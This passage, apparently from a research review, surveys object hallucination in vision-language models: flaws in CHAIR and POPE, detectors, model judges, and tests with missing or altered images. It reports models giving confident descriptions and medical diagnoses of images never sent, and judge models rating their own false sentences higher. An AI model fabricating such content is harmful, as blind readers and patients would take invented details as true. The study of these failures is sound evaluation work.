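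The importance of the fault depends on how many real errors a model makes. The following calculation, for 1,000 object mentions from each of two models, combines the rates in ordinary captions with the shares that CHAIR flags in NAME-Bench.

| Per 1,000 mentions | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Non-assertive mentions | 13 | 50 |
| Asserted mentions | 987 | 950 |
| Hallucinations among the asserted mentions | 278 | 63 |
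| Hallucinations that CHAIR flags | 256 | 43 |
| Non-assertive mentions that CHAIR flags | 6 | 25 |
| Spurious share of these flags | 2% | 37% |

The fault is negligible for LLaVA-1.5. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, more than a third of the flags are spurious, partly because its output contains more hedges and denials and much less invention. Hsu and colleagues put the share at 28% to 37% for the four newer models. These figures are illustrative, because NAME-Bench deliberately oversamples non-assertive mentions and may contain a different mix of them from ordinary captions.

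The spurious share also depends on whether hedges count as claims. "Possibly a bird" could be a weak claim that a bird is there, and a reader might reasonably call it an error if there is no bird. Hedges make up about half of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's non-assertive mentions in the benchmark. Counting them as claims would lower its spurious share to about 17%, still far above LLaVA-1.5's.

Training a model to get a low CHAIR score may therefore make it stop hedging and stop mentioning what is absent. Neither change makes the captions more accurate, and both could hurt blind readers, who may want to know that no cars are visible or that a detail is uncertain.

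COCO's labels may also omit objects that are in the photographs. CHAIR accepts 8% of the objects that LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated according to the labels, and 32% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's, because people named the same objects in their captions of those photographs. COCO's labellers may have overlooked them. If all of those objects were really there, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's error rate would be 4.5% instead of 6.6%.

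### Detectors that look inside the model

Some software tries to detect hallucinations while the model is writing. These detectors score each mention of an object using signals inside the captioning model, such as how much weight it places on the image vectors when it produces a word. Hsu and colleagues tested twelve detectors, setting each to flag 10% of correct mentions. At that setting, they flagged between 14% and 80% of non-assertive mentions, which don't claim that the object is present. SVAR, which measures attention to the image, flagged at least 97% of denials, probably because nothing in the picture corresponds to the word "cars" in "no cars are visible".

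Part of the detectors' success comes from where a word appears in the caption. Invented objects tend to come late, so a program that uses only position can do fairly well. Detectors are usually scored by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong mention as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing scores 0.5. Position alone scores 0.81 on LLaVA-1.5 and about 0.7 on the newer models. When the researchers compared only mentions at similar positions, a detector called PAS fell to between 0.51 and 0.53. Detectors trained on the model's internal vectors kept most of their accuracy.

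For LLaVA-1.5, retraining with about 100 non-assertive examples reduced the false alarms on such mentions to between 4% and 6%. The newer models needed five to ten times as many examples, and the detectors then caught fewer real hallucinations. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share that the detector Lookback Lens caught fell from 64% to 51%.

### Fewer errors or fuller descriptions

A measure that counted only errors would favour short captions, even if its labels were perfect and it were applied only to real claims. Longer captions have more chances to be wrong, and a larger share of their mentions can also be wrong, because a model that names more objects usually has to include some that it identifies with lower confidence.

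Suppose a model can name five objects in an image, with probabilities of 99%, 97%, 95%, 80% and 60% of being right. If it names only the first three, 3% of its mentions will be wrong on average, compared with about 14% if it names all five. The longer caption adds an average of 1.4 true objects and 0.6 false ones. Which caption is more useful depends on the reader, but the shorter one always gets the better error score.

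Li and colleagues' results show how large this effect can be. When asked for a brief description, InstructBLIP wrote captions about a twelfth as long as LLaVA's, and only 3.4% of them named an absent object, against 62.7% of LLaVA's. Length doesn't explain everything, since MiniGPT-4 wrote longer captions than LLaVA but named absent objects in only 31.5% of them. But a reader can't tell from the scores alone how much of InstructBLIP's lead came from better recognition and how much from writing shorter captions.

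One remedy is to score accuracy and completeness separately. In *Trust but Verify*, Prabhu, Purushwalkam and colleagues do this with a test called PROVE (Programmatic VLM Evaluation). They start from 5,000 photographs with detailed human descriptions averaging 136 words. A language model breaks each description into small facts, such as "there are puppies" and "the puppies number four", and arranges them in a scene graph, a network of objects with their attributes and relations. The average graph has about 41 facts.

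A language model then writes questions and answers about the picture, along with a short program that looks up each answer in the graph. The researchers discard a question if its program crashes or returns a different answer from the model's. Further checks remove about half of the rest, leaving about 10,600 questions.

To score a response, a language model breaks it into facts in the same way. Helpfulness is the share of the facts in the correct answer that the response contains, leaving out facts that the question already gave away. Truthfulness is the share of the facts in the response that the full description or the image supports. In simplified form, suppose the question is what the woman on the café bench is holding, and the answer is "a folded apron":

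| Response | Helpfulness | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| "An apron." | 1 of 2 facts | 1 of 1 |
| "A folded apron." | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| "A folded apron, next to two cups." | 2 of 2 | 2 of 4 |

The third response answers the question fully but invents two facts, that there are cups and that there are two of them. A single score would not show both results. Prabhu and colleagues found that the more helpful models they tested often hallucinated more, and that recent progress had made models more helpful but not necessarily more truthful. They tested answers about particular facts rather than whole captions, so the trade-off may be stronger or weaker in alt text.

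Whoever uses the two scores also has to decide how much each one matters. Someone choosing software to describe medicine packets would presumably give truthfulness far more weight than someone choosing software for holiday albums.

### Models as judges

Many tests now use a language model to grade responses. Prabhu and colleagues show how this goes wrong when the judge has too little information. In their example, a model is asked how many puppies are in a picture and correctly replies that there are four labradoodle puppies. The judge has only a short caption that mentions four puppies on a rug, so it scores the reply 1 out of 5 because the caption doesn't confirm the breed. Such a judge will give lower scores to models that add more correct detail.

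A judge that can see the image might avoid this mistake. *HalDec-Bench* tests how well vision-language models judge sentences about images. People marked about 104,300 such sentences as correct or incorrect and set aside those they could not decide on. Any error counted, including a wrong colour or number. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each made an error in 6.5% of their sentences, compared with about 27% for ShareGPT, an older captioning model.

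Each judge saw one image and one sentence and scored how well the sentence matched the image, from 0 to 100. The table shows AUROC as a percentage, so random guessing would score about 50. The average covers captions by eight models.

| Judge | ShareGPT's captions | GPT-4o's captions | GPT-5's captions | Gemini 3 Pro's captions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.2 | 80.7 | 75.8 | 54.2 | 79.8 |
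| GPT-5 | 85.4 | 72.3 | 69.8 | 60.4 | 77.9 |
| Llama-4 (400B) | 81.1 | 71.9 | 65.1 | 53.0 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4o | 75.8 | 58.2 | 55.9 | 58.9 | 65.9 |

The judges did much better on ShareGPT's captions than on those of stronger models, whose mistakes tend to be small. No judge in the study scored above 62.2 on Gemini 3 Pro's captions. Newer judges will probably do better on these sentences, but they will have to grade newer captions with subtler mistakes.

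Because errors are rare, most of the sentences a judge flags would be correct. The best result on GPT-5's captions was an AUROC of about 76, which would let a judge catch roughly 70% of the wrong sentences while wrongly flagging 30% of the correct ones. If 65 of 1,000 sentences are wrong, the judge would catch about 46 of them but also flag about 280 correct ones, so only one flag in seven would point to a real error.

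The judges also have biases. Gemini 3 Pro was the best judge overall but was close to guessing on its own captions, partly because those captions were hard for every judge. GPT-4o also gave higher scores to its own false sentences than to Llama-4's. Both GPT-4o and Llama-4 gave higher scores to sentences from the beginning of a caption, whether true or false, although they saw each sentence alone. Opening sentences tend to be general, and *HalDec-Bench* suggests that judges favour them because such sentences are common in training data. Judges were worst at spotting errors in number and in the direction something faces.

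Finding the exact words that are wrong is harder still. DetailVerifyBench, the test by Wang and colleagues, contains 1,000 images with captions averaging more than 200 words. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the captions and people corrected them, so comparing the two versions shows which words were wrong. Errors occurred in 26% of the captions for nature photographs, 68% for screenshots and 90% for film posters.

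The researchers then asked models to copy each caption and mark the wrong words. The best $F_1$ on these real errors was 0.13, from the open model Qwen3.5-397B. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.12, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.07. A model loses points for marking a word too many or too few, but this strictness can't be the main reason for the low scores, because most of the models did far better on errors the researchers had planted. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.66 on those and GPT-5.4 scored 0.45, although Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 0.09.

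Planted errors are popular because they are easy to produce. A test made from them ranks models in nearly the same order as one made from real errors (a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 means the same order). They are useful for comparing models but usually overstate how many real errors a model will find. In one real case, a caption listed the Safari icon in the dock of a Mac screenshot, although the icon was missing. Most models overlooked the error, presumably because the icon is nearly always there.

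A model's agreement with people depends heavily on which part of the judging it does. GPT-4o matched human labellers 91% of the time in NAME-Bench, when it only had to decide what a sentence claims. Its average AUROC in *HalDec-Bench*, when it had to check sentences against images, was 66. The two numbers measure different things, but the gap is a reason to prefer designs such as PROVE's, in which a model breaks up the text and most of the facts come from people. Where no human description exists, a developer can at least have people check a sample, avoid using a model to grade its own captions, and combine several judges. Averaging the scores of GPT-5-mini and a smaller version of Llama-4 raised AUROC on GPT-4o's captions from 69.7 to 73.9.

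Weak judges can still be good enough for some jobs. When Llama-4 scored GPT-4o's sentences and the researchers kept only the top fifth, 5.0% of those were wrong. That suits a developer who is collecting training data and can throw the rest away, but not a website that needs alt text for every picture.

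## What do models say when the picture is missing or unusual?

Most kitchens have a stove, so "a kitchen with a stove" is usually a correct caption even if the model made little use of the photograph. Ordinary pictures therefore reveal little about whether a model relies on the image or on word patterns from its training, because both lead to the same words. To separate the two, some researchers ask about an image without supplying it, and others alter the image so that the usual answer is wrong.

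### Descriptions of images that nobody sent

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked several leading models 200 questions about images without attaching any. The question set, Phantom-0, covers 20 categories, including chest X-rays, birds, licence plates, circuit diagrams and paintings. A typical question is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The researchers counted an answer as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty.

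The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages for more than 60% of the questions on average. The researchers then added an instruction, common in tests of such models, to base all statements on the visual evidence. The mirage rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models, presumably because the instruction implies that there is an image.

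The answers were often very specific. Asked the same question about a tissue slide, GPT-5 named kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle, and both gave anatomical details in support. Gemini 3 Pro gave a full Texas licence plate number and a count of 98 people in a crowd.

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, and told it that an image was attached when none was. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases, including heart attacks and skin cancer, together outnumbered them. Most moles are harmless, so these answers don't match how common the conditions are in the general population. They may be closer to a language prior, which reflects what people write about, since people rarely write about a normal mole.

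The mirage rates are approximate. GPT-5 judged all the answers, including its own, and anything it didn't flag counted as a mirage, so a reply that declined to answer for some other reason could have counted too. Every question was also worded as if an image were attached. A person would still ask where the picture was, but the rates apply only to questions worded this way.

A website that requests alt text by sending "describe this image for a blind reader" with every upload may send it with a file that failed to load. The reader would then get a fluent description of an image the model never received. Asadi and colleagues found that models detected a missing image more often in the companies' own chat apps than when other software called them directly. Adding the words "Number of attachments: 1" removed this advantage. Captioning software can avoid the problem by checking that the image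 has arrived before calling the model.

### How much of a test score needs the image

Models without images also do surprisingly well on tests of visual understanding. Asadi and colleagues measure this with a mirage score:

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}} \times 100\%$$

The paper evaluates four models on six widely used tests, three medical and three general. Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The share ranged from 60% to 99% on individual tests, with the medical tests toward the upper end. The paper reports that for every model on every test, the accuracy without images was larger than the accuracy the images added.

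The mirage score doesn't correct for lucky guesses. On a yes-or-no test, a model that is right 75% of the time with images would get a mirage score of 67% if it guessed at random without them. For three of the tests, the paper also gives how many questions models answered correctly without images, so their accuracy can be compared with random guessing.

| Test | Random guessing | Model | With images | Without images | Mirage score |
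|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (college subjects) | 25% | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% |
| | | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 20% | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% |
| | | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 20% | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% |
| | | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% |

Two of Gemini 3 Pro's mirage scores are below 50%, so the images added more there than the text alone provided. This contradicts the paper's claim about every pairing, unless the counts come from a separate run. Allowing for lucky guesses widens the difference between the models. On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 keeps 57% of its lead over random guessing without the images, and Gemini 3 Pro keeps 25%.

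Both models still beat random guessing without images, so the questions must contain clues to the answers. The clearest demonstration comes from ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model, with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of these questions without the X-rays. On questions it had not trained on, it outperformed all the leading vision-language models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It could not process X-rays, so it got these answers from patterns in the questions and answer options. This is strong evidence that the test does not reliably measure the ability to read X-rays, but weaker evidence about how other models reach their answers, because they had not had this training.

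GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three tests in the table when the prompt said that the image had been removed and asked for a best guess than when the prompt didn't mention that the image was missing. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 subjects, better in 5 and the same in 2. Asadi and colleagues infer that the model works differently when it behaves as if an image were present, and picks up cues that it doesn't use when guessing. This may be right, but the guessing prompt also asked for a written reason, which could have affected the answers, and the comparison covers only one model. Still, the result casts doubt on the usual way of finding questions that don't need an image, which is to tell a model to guess.

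B-Clean, the method proposed by Asadi and colleagues, discards every question that at least one of the compared models answers correctly without the image. With three models, this removed about three quarters of the questions from each test. The models may have answered many of these correctly by luck. If three models guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions. The remaining questions probably include many whose wording suggests a wrong answer. Even with the images, GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% on the remaining MicroVQA questions, below the 20% expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues advise using the cleaned tests only to compare the models that took part in the cleaning.

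### Does the same thing happen when the image is there?

Captions give good reason to think that models do use images, and Asadi and colleagues do not claim that they never do. The prompt "Describe this image" contains no patient history or answer options to help a model guess. A model that ignored the photograph might be right when it mentioned people, who appear in many pictures, but it could hardly name the right animals, vehicles and furniture in photograph after photograph. Yet the newer open models that Hsu and colleagues tested were right in more than nine out of ten asserted mentions.

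Even with a picture, a caption can include details the model didn't see. If a shop sign is too blurred to read, the model may fill in a likely name. Text accompanying the picture, such as a headline or the words of a post, provides cues like those in the test questions. In the café example, the word "café" alone makes coffee cups likely.

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for this behaviour in answers to images that were present. They asked each question with and without its image. They labelled the answer given with the image as mirage-like if the two answers agreed and used similar words, and as not mirage-like if the model objected to the missing image. They set most other cases aside. To keep the label from being predictable from the wording, they had a language model rephrase each question four times and looked for questions where a small change of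 wording switched the label.

They then trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict whether an answer would stay the same without the picture, using the numbers inside the model while it processed the image. Guessing would be right half the time. On VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images, the probes were right 75% of the time for Ovis2.5-2B and 72% for the much larger Qwen3-32B-VL. A classifier that used only the text of the answers reached 62% and 59%. The numbers inside the model therefore contain some information about whether the answer would change. On the other two tests, the probes sometimes beat the text classifier by only one to three points.

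Another probe compared the model's internal state with and without the image and was correct up to 98% of the time. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the labels also came from comparing the model with and without the image.

A more basic weakness is that the labels can count an answer as mirage-like even when the model used the image properly. For example, a model may correctly find no pneumonia in a healthy chest X-ray, then give the same answer when the X-ray is missing because "no" is the likelier answer. Ben-Levi and colleagues describe their labels as heuristic and their evidence as correlational.

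They also suggest that mirages come in two forms. In one, the text of the question is enough to suggest an answer, and the model ignores the picture. In the other, the text is not enough, and the model behaves as if it had a particular picture that doesn't exist. To measure how much the text helps, they compare the probability of the correct answer $a^*$ after the question $Q$ with its probability after an empty prompt $Q_\emptyset$, such as "What is the answer?":

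$$\mathrm{PHI}(Q) = \log p(a^* \mid Q) - \log p(a^* \mid Q_\emptyset)$$

This Prior Harnessing Index is positive when the question's wording makes the correct answer more likely, and negative when it makes it less likely. For Ovis2.5-2B, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. Mirage-like answers were also easiest to detect on VQA-RAD, where 98% of the questions that produced them seemed to need the image, compared with 58% and 50% on the other two tests. The two forms of mirage remain a hypothesis, since nobody has yet changed the internal states and observed the effect on the answers. If the hypothesis holds, mirages in captions should mostly be of the imaginary-picture form, because a request for a caption contains so little text.

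### Sheep in empty fields

A milder test than removing the image is to keep it but change what usually appears together in it. In an early example from 2018, Janelle Shane, who writes the blog AI Weirdness, tried Microsoft's Azure captioning service on ordinary photographs and described the results in *Do Neural Nets Dream of Electric Sheep?* The service reported sheep in green, hilly fields that had none. It also often mislabeled sheep in unusual places. It labeled sheep indoors as cats and a sheep in someone's arms as a dog, and it made a similar mistake with goats in trees, which it labeled as birds.

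Shane picked striking cases, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. They do show that relying on the setting can cause opposite errors, such as reporting sheep in an empty field and missing a real one in a living room. The sheep in the living room is an example of covariate shift, because the setting is unusual but the correct label is still "sheep".

Captioning systems also guessed people's gender from their surroundings. In *Women Also Snowboard* (2018), Hendricks, Burns and colleagues showed that a system could call a person at a desk a man because of the computer rather than the person's appearance. COCO's captions mention more men than women, and the systems exaggerated the imbalance. The researchers changed the training to reward the system for giving "man" and "woman" equal probability when the person was masked out, and for making a confident choice when the person was visible.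 The system then had to rely on the person rather than the surroundings. Appearance is still an uncertain guide to gender, and a caption that uses "person" avoids the guess.

Current models cope much better with misleading settings, which hardly affected GPT-5 in the multi-image test by Min and colleagues.

### Five-legged animals and four-striped shoes

Altered images are a harder test than asking whether an object is present, because the model has to notice a wrong detail in a subject it recognises correctly. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, showed models animals with an extra leg and altered versions of well-known logos and flags, and asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" They rejected altered images of poor quality or with a debatable answer. The five models tested (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and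 o4-mini) answered every question about a set of unaltered images correctly.

| Subject | Alteration | Correct answers, average of five models |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.1% |
| Game boards | A row or column added or removed | 2.3% |
| Logos | For example, a fourth stripe on an Adidas-like shoe | 6.1% |
| Flags | A star or stripe added or removed | 9.3% |
| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.4% |
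| Chess pieces | One piece removed or replaced at the start of a game | 26.3% |
| Optical illusions | Half of them changed so that the usual answer is wrong | 50.9% |

Average accuracy was 17.05% overall and 11.4% without the illusions. The illusions raise the average because their questions have only two possible answers, and random guessing would do as well as the models did. Across all seven subjects, 75.7% of the answers were the ones the researchers had predicted from common knowledge, such as four legs for a five-legged puma.

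Poor counting explains some of the failures. An extra row on a Go board is hard to notice, and people working under time pressure scored anywhere from about 45% to 96%. But poor counting can't explain the errors on animals, where the counts are three or five and the wrong answers are so consistent. Simpler questions, such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", didn't help much. The correct answer for the altered images was always "no", but the models answered correctly only 25% of the time.

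When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds, accuracy rose from 17% to 38%, and the share of answers that followed common knowledge fell from 76% to 35%. They conclude that the background encourages the usual answer, much as Shane's fields encouraged the answer "sheep". A plain background also makes parts easier to count, which could explain some of the gain. Asking the models to check their answers or to rely only on the image made little difference.

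A caption would often hide this weakness. "A dog standing on grass" is true of a dog with five legs, but it omits what most people would mention first. CHAIR and POPE would count no error because the dog is there.

### Newer models on altered images

Some later models do far better on this test than the best model in 2025, o4-mini, which scored 20%. *Seed2.0*, the announcement of a model family from the Chinese technology company ByteDance, lists scores for a test called "VLMsAreBiased", apparently the one by Vo and colleagues. Seed2.0 Pro scored 77.4%, its predecessor Seed1.8 62%, Gemini 3 Pro 50.6%, GPT-5.2 28% and Claude Opus 4.5 21.4%. ByteDance is comparing its own product with competitors, and the announcement doesn't state which of the test's questions it used. The test has also been public since 2025, so the higher scores may come partly from training on similar alterations.

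New images give a fairer idea of how well current models perform. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of images that differ in one small, countable feature, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. They tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, mostly with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

| | Normal images | Altered images |
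|---|---|---|
| People (majority of 25 answers) | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |

The best open models on the altered images, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, got 64.6% and 62.1% of them right, so the most accurate model on normal images was not the best at noticing changes. The human scores somewhat overstate how well one person would do, because they use the majority answer of 25 people. Even so, the difference between the columns is hard to explain by difficulty, since people did almost equally well on both.

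When the models were wrong about an altered image, they gave the normal count 77% of the time. Each question had four options, so picking a wrong answer at random would give the normal count only about a third of the time. Models missed removals more often than additions, giving the normal count in about two thirds of cases when something was missing, such as one of four legs, and in 22% to 36% of cases when something was extra. Missing parts are also more common in daily life. A caption that gives a three-legged dog four legs, or describes a second-hand chair with a missing part as complete, would misinform a blind reader about an important detail.

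Several changes helped a little. Warning the models that some images were altered raised their accuracy on those images from 49.5% to 53.8%, and blurring everything except the parts to be counted helped about as much. Turning on reasoning in four open models added about four points. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question changed almost nothing, so the models evidently got the usual count by recognising the subject in the picture, not by reading its name.

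*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports a smaller drop on a test that covers several domains, including counting and fashion. GPT-5 fell from 78.3% on the original images to 46.7% on the altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. Most of the errors again matched what the models would expect to see. Both models also missed more than a fifth of the questions about the original images, so the alterations explain only part of their failure on the altered ones.

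### Choosing pictures that models get wrong

The lowest recent scores come from *SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a test made up of questions that a leading model got wrong. The researchers generated unusual images with questions, discarded those that Gemini 3.5 Flash answered correctly, and had people check the rest. Six models then scored between 17.8% and 31.3%. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 22.3%, but the selection ensured that it would do badly. The other five models weren't used to select the questions, but questions that one leading model gets wrong are likely to be hard for others too. The scores therefore don't show how often models fail on unusual pictures in general. On the older test by Vo and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 60.3%, although that figure may include yes-or-no questions.

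The selection is more useful for showing what kinds of picture still cause trouble. In one group, an unexpected object replaces a familiar one, such as a toaster where a laboratory would have a microscope. The model has to say whether each object is in the original image and whether each is in the altered one, and a case counts only if all four answers are correct. No model got more than 10% of these cases right, and the average was 4.2%, compared with about 6% for random guessing. This looks like the same problem as Shane's sheep, but it is compatible with the small effect that Min and colleagues found. They used pictures with misleading settings too, but didn't discard the ones that a strong model got right. Misleading settings seem to cause few errors on average but to cause them reliably in certain pictures.

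Other groups showed familiar objects in the wrong material, such as a furry ceramic mug, or with the wrong number of parts. Scores ranged from 28% to 52% for the wrong material and from 14% to 26% for the wrong number of parts. The low scores don't seem to be due to the images looking artificial. When Lan and colleagues altered 20 real photographs to show the wrong number of parts, Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 30% correctly, compared with 26% for the generated images, though 20 photographs are too few for a precise comparison.

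The last group is close to a mirage, because the image is present but doesn't contain the answer, as when a question asks what is inside a closed box. The correct choice is always "unknown", which Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose 58% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 11%. A caption writer faces the same choice whenever a picture doesn't show something readers would like to know, and these results don't suggest that models can be relied on to leave it out.

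### Rare things and new things

Altered images show a familiar subject in an unfamiliar form, but in photographs from places that the training data barely cover, the subject itself may be unfamiliar. WorldVQA, a test from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, measures how well models can name what a picture shows. It has 3,500 pairs of images and questions in nine categories. According to the news digest *Seedance creates new movie-making interface*, a general answer such as "dog" counts as wrong if the question is about the breed. The Decoder's *Best multimodal models still can't crack 50 percent* reports that the subjects range from common ones, such as famous landmarks and brand logos, to rare ones, such as obscure objects, plant and animal species, and cultural artifacts from around the world.

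Gemini 3 Pro scored highest in Moonshot's comparison at 47.4%, just ahead of Moonshot's own Kimi K2.5 at 46.3%. ByteDance later tested several of the same models and got results within two points of Moonshot's, which makes both sets more credible. ByteDance's announcements for Seed2.0 and *Seed2.1* also allow a comparison of successive models.

| Model family | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
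| Seed Pro | 49.9% (2.0) | 53.0% (2.1) |
| Gemini Pro | 47.5% (3) | 44.3% (3.1) |
| Claude Opus | 36.6% (4.5) | 35.9% (4.7) |
| GPT | 26.3% (5.2) | 34.6% (5.5) |

Only GPT improved by much, and two of the families got slightly worse, whereas some models made large gains on altered images. A model can learn to count legs more carefully on any animal, but care won't help it name a regional dish or local instrument that was missing from its training data. The scores combine all the subjects, so they don't show how far accuracy falls for any particular region.

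A low score on WorldVQA doesn't mean that most captions of unusual things are false. "A stringed instrument with a long neck" would fail the test but still be a good caption. A vague caption like this is safer than one that names a similar but better-known thing, because a blind reader will take the wrong name as correct.

Anything that first appeared after the training cutoff is rarer still, since no training image can show it. The model can still describe a new object's shape and colour, copy any lettering on it, and recognise a new phone as a phone. A redesign is more likely to mislead it. If a country adds a star to its flag or a company redraws its logo, the new version is in effect an altered image of the old one. Models did poorly on altered flags, so a model might well describe the old design, at least until its developer trains a new version or gives it access to current information.

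## Why do models describe absent objects, and which remedies work?

Researchers have proposed at least five explanations for why a model describes a cup when the table in the picture is empty. A single error may have several causes, so the most informative experiments change one thing at a time, such as one object in the picture or one phrase in the prompt, and record how the answers change.

### Objects that often appear together

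Training photographs of laid tables usually contain forks, so a model that mentions a fork whenever it describes a laid table will usually be right. Models did worst on POPE's questions about absent objects that often appear alongside those in the picture, but the labels for those questions are also the least reliable.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-HalBench*, tested the explanation by replacing one object in a COCO photograph with something that rarely appears beside the others. In one picture, a bear replaces a person on skis. They made 1,387 such images from 757 photographs and asked nine models about objects, such as a snowboard, that were absent from both versions but often accompany the replaced object. If the person's presence caused the false "yes" answers, replacing the person should reduce them.

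Error rates fell for all nine models, but by less than three percentage points for seven of them. GPT-4o wrongly said yes to 9.0% of these questions before the change and 7.5% after it, so about a sixth of its errors seem to have depended on the replaced object. Kimi-VL's rate fell by about two fifths, from 24.8% to 14.6%. These figures may understate the effect of co-occurrence, because the skis and snow still in the picture also suggest a snowboard.

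The models also became slightly worse at recognising unchanged objects, such as the skis, with accuracy falling by 1.8 to 8.1 points. They may have relied on the person to recognise the skis, but the editing software may also have damaged the skis while painting the bear. Xu and colleagues discarded poor images by hand, which reduces such damage but doesn't rule it out.

They also suggest that newer models may be more susceptible to co-occurrence, partly because Qwen2.5-VL-7B missed 27.3% of the inserted objects. This is weak evidence, because the model answers "no" more often than most models do and also missed 30.0% of the ordinary objects it was asked about in the original photographs.

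### The words already in the caption

Another explanation is that the language prior gains influence as a caption gets longer, because each new word depends on more text while the image stays the same. In *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025) examined 16,000 InstructBLIP captions whose errors people had marked, and found that most errors came late in the caption.

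In another experiment, LLaVA-1.5 captioned a photograph, then received the same caption word by word without the photograph. The two sets of next-token probabilities were nearly identical at many positions. Some of this similarity is expected, since words like "of" and "the" are predictable without a picture. The words that began a sentence depended more on the image than the words that followed did.

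In a further experiment, the researchers asked LLaVA-1.5 whether each object named in 500 of its captions was in the image. It answered no for about 10% of the objects, and object-detection software usually did not find those objects either. In these cases, the model could answer correctly from the image but had still named the object in its caption. It must also have answered yes for many absent objects, though, because between 13% and 28% of its mentions are wrong, depending on how researchers count them.

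Errors late in a caption also have more ordinary explanations. A caption usually starts with the largest objects and moves on to smaller ones, which are harder to identify. Sun and colleagues point out that LLaVA-1.5 follows a fixed pattern from its instruction tuning, in which it opens with "This image features" and begins a later paragraph with "In addition to". To complete that later sentence, the model has to name more objects, even if the picture has none left to describe.

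To test whether earlier words matter in themselves, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, had a model continue two versions of the same opening, one plain and one with extra adjectives but no extra objects. With continuations of equal length, 20.0% of those following the plain opening named an absent object, compared with 31.7% of those following the richer one. The share of object mentions that were wrong hardly changed, from 23.7% to 24.1%. The extra adjectives evidently changed what the model went on to write, but they didn't make each mention much less reliable.

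Some researchers have gone further and argued that models invent objects when they pay too little attention to the image, that is, when they give the image vectors too little weight. Averaged over whole captions, this weight is lower for invented objects than for real ones. In *HaloProbe*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) showed that the difference is misleading. The weight falls towards the end of a caption for all objects, and invented objects tend to come late. Made-up numbers show how this can reverse a comparison:

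| | Attention early in the caption | Attention late in the caption | Share of mentions that come early | Average attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real objects | 10 | 4 | 80% | 8.8 |
| Invented objects | 11 | 5 | 20% | 6.2 |

In this example, invented objects get more attention at both positions but less on average. The researchers found much the same pattern in LLaVA-1.5's captions for 5,000 photographs, where invented objects got at least as much attention as real ones at most positions. Repetition also distorts the average, because captions mention real objects repeatedly and later mentions get less attention than first ones. So a model can give the image plenty of attention and still produce the wrong word.

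### Details that the encoder may lose

If the image encoder discards the difference between a cup and a small vase, no later component can recover it. Cropping gives some support to this account, since a small object fills more patches in a cropped picture and models then find objects they missed in the full scene. But lost detail better explains why models miss objects than why they invent them.

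In *Do Vision Encoders Truly Explain Object Hallucination?*, Oh and Hwang (2026) question whether the encoder is the main limit. They used OHD-Caps, a test of whether software can tell a correct caption from versions with hallucinated objects. The usual method, CLIPScore, measures how close the image's vector is to the vector for the whole caption, which one wrong noun in a long caption may barely change. Oh and Hwang's version also compares the image with the caption's individual nouns. This improved accuracy by 39.6% with no further training, so the encoder's output must have contained information that CLIPScore did not use.

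Oh and Hwang say that they mainly studied choosing between finished captions, which is easier than writing one. However, evidence from inside a complete model also supports their conclusion. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) took POPE questions that LLaVA-1.5 had answered with "yes", rightly or wrongly, and trained simple classifiers to predict from the model's internal vectors whether the object was really there. The classifiers did this well from the eighth of the language model's 32 layers onwards. Information about the object's absence had therefore reached the language model, which answered "yes" anyway. Some objects are surely too small or blurred for the encoder, but that does not explain all of these errors.

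### Captions that name things outside the picture

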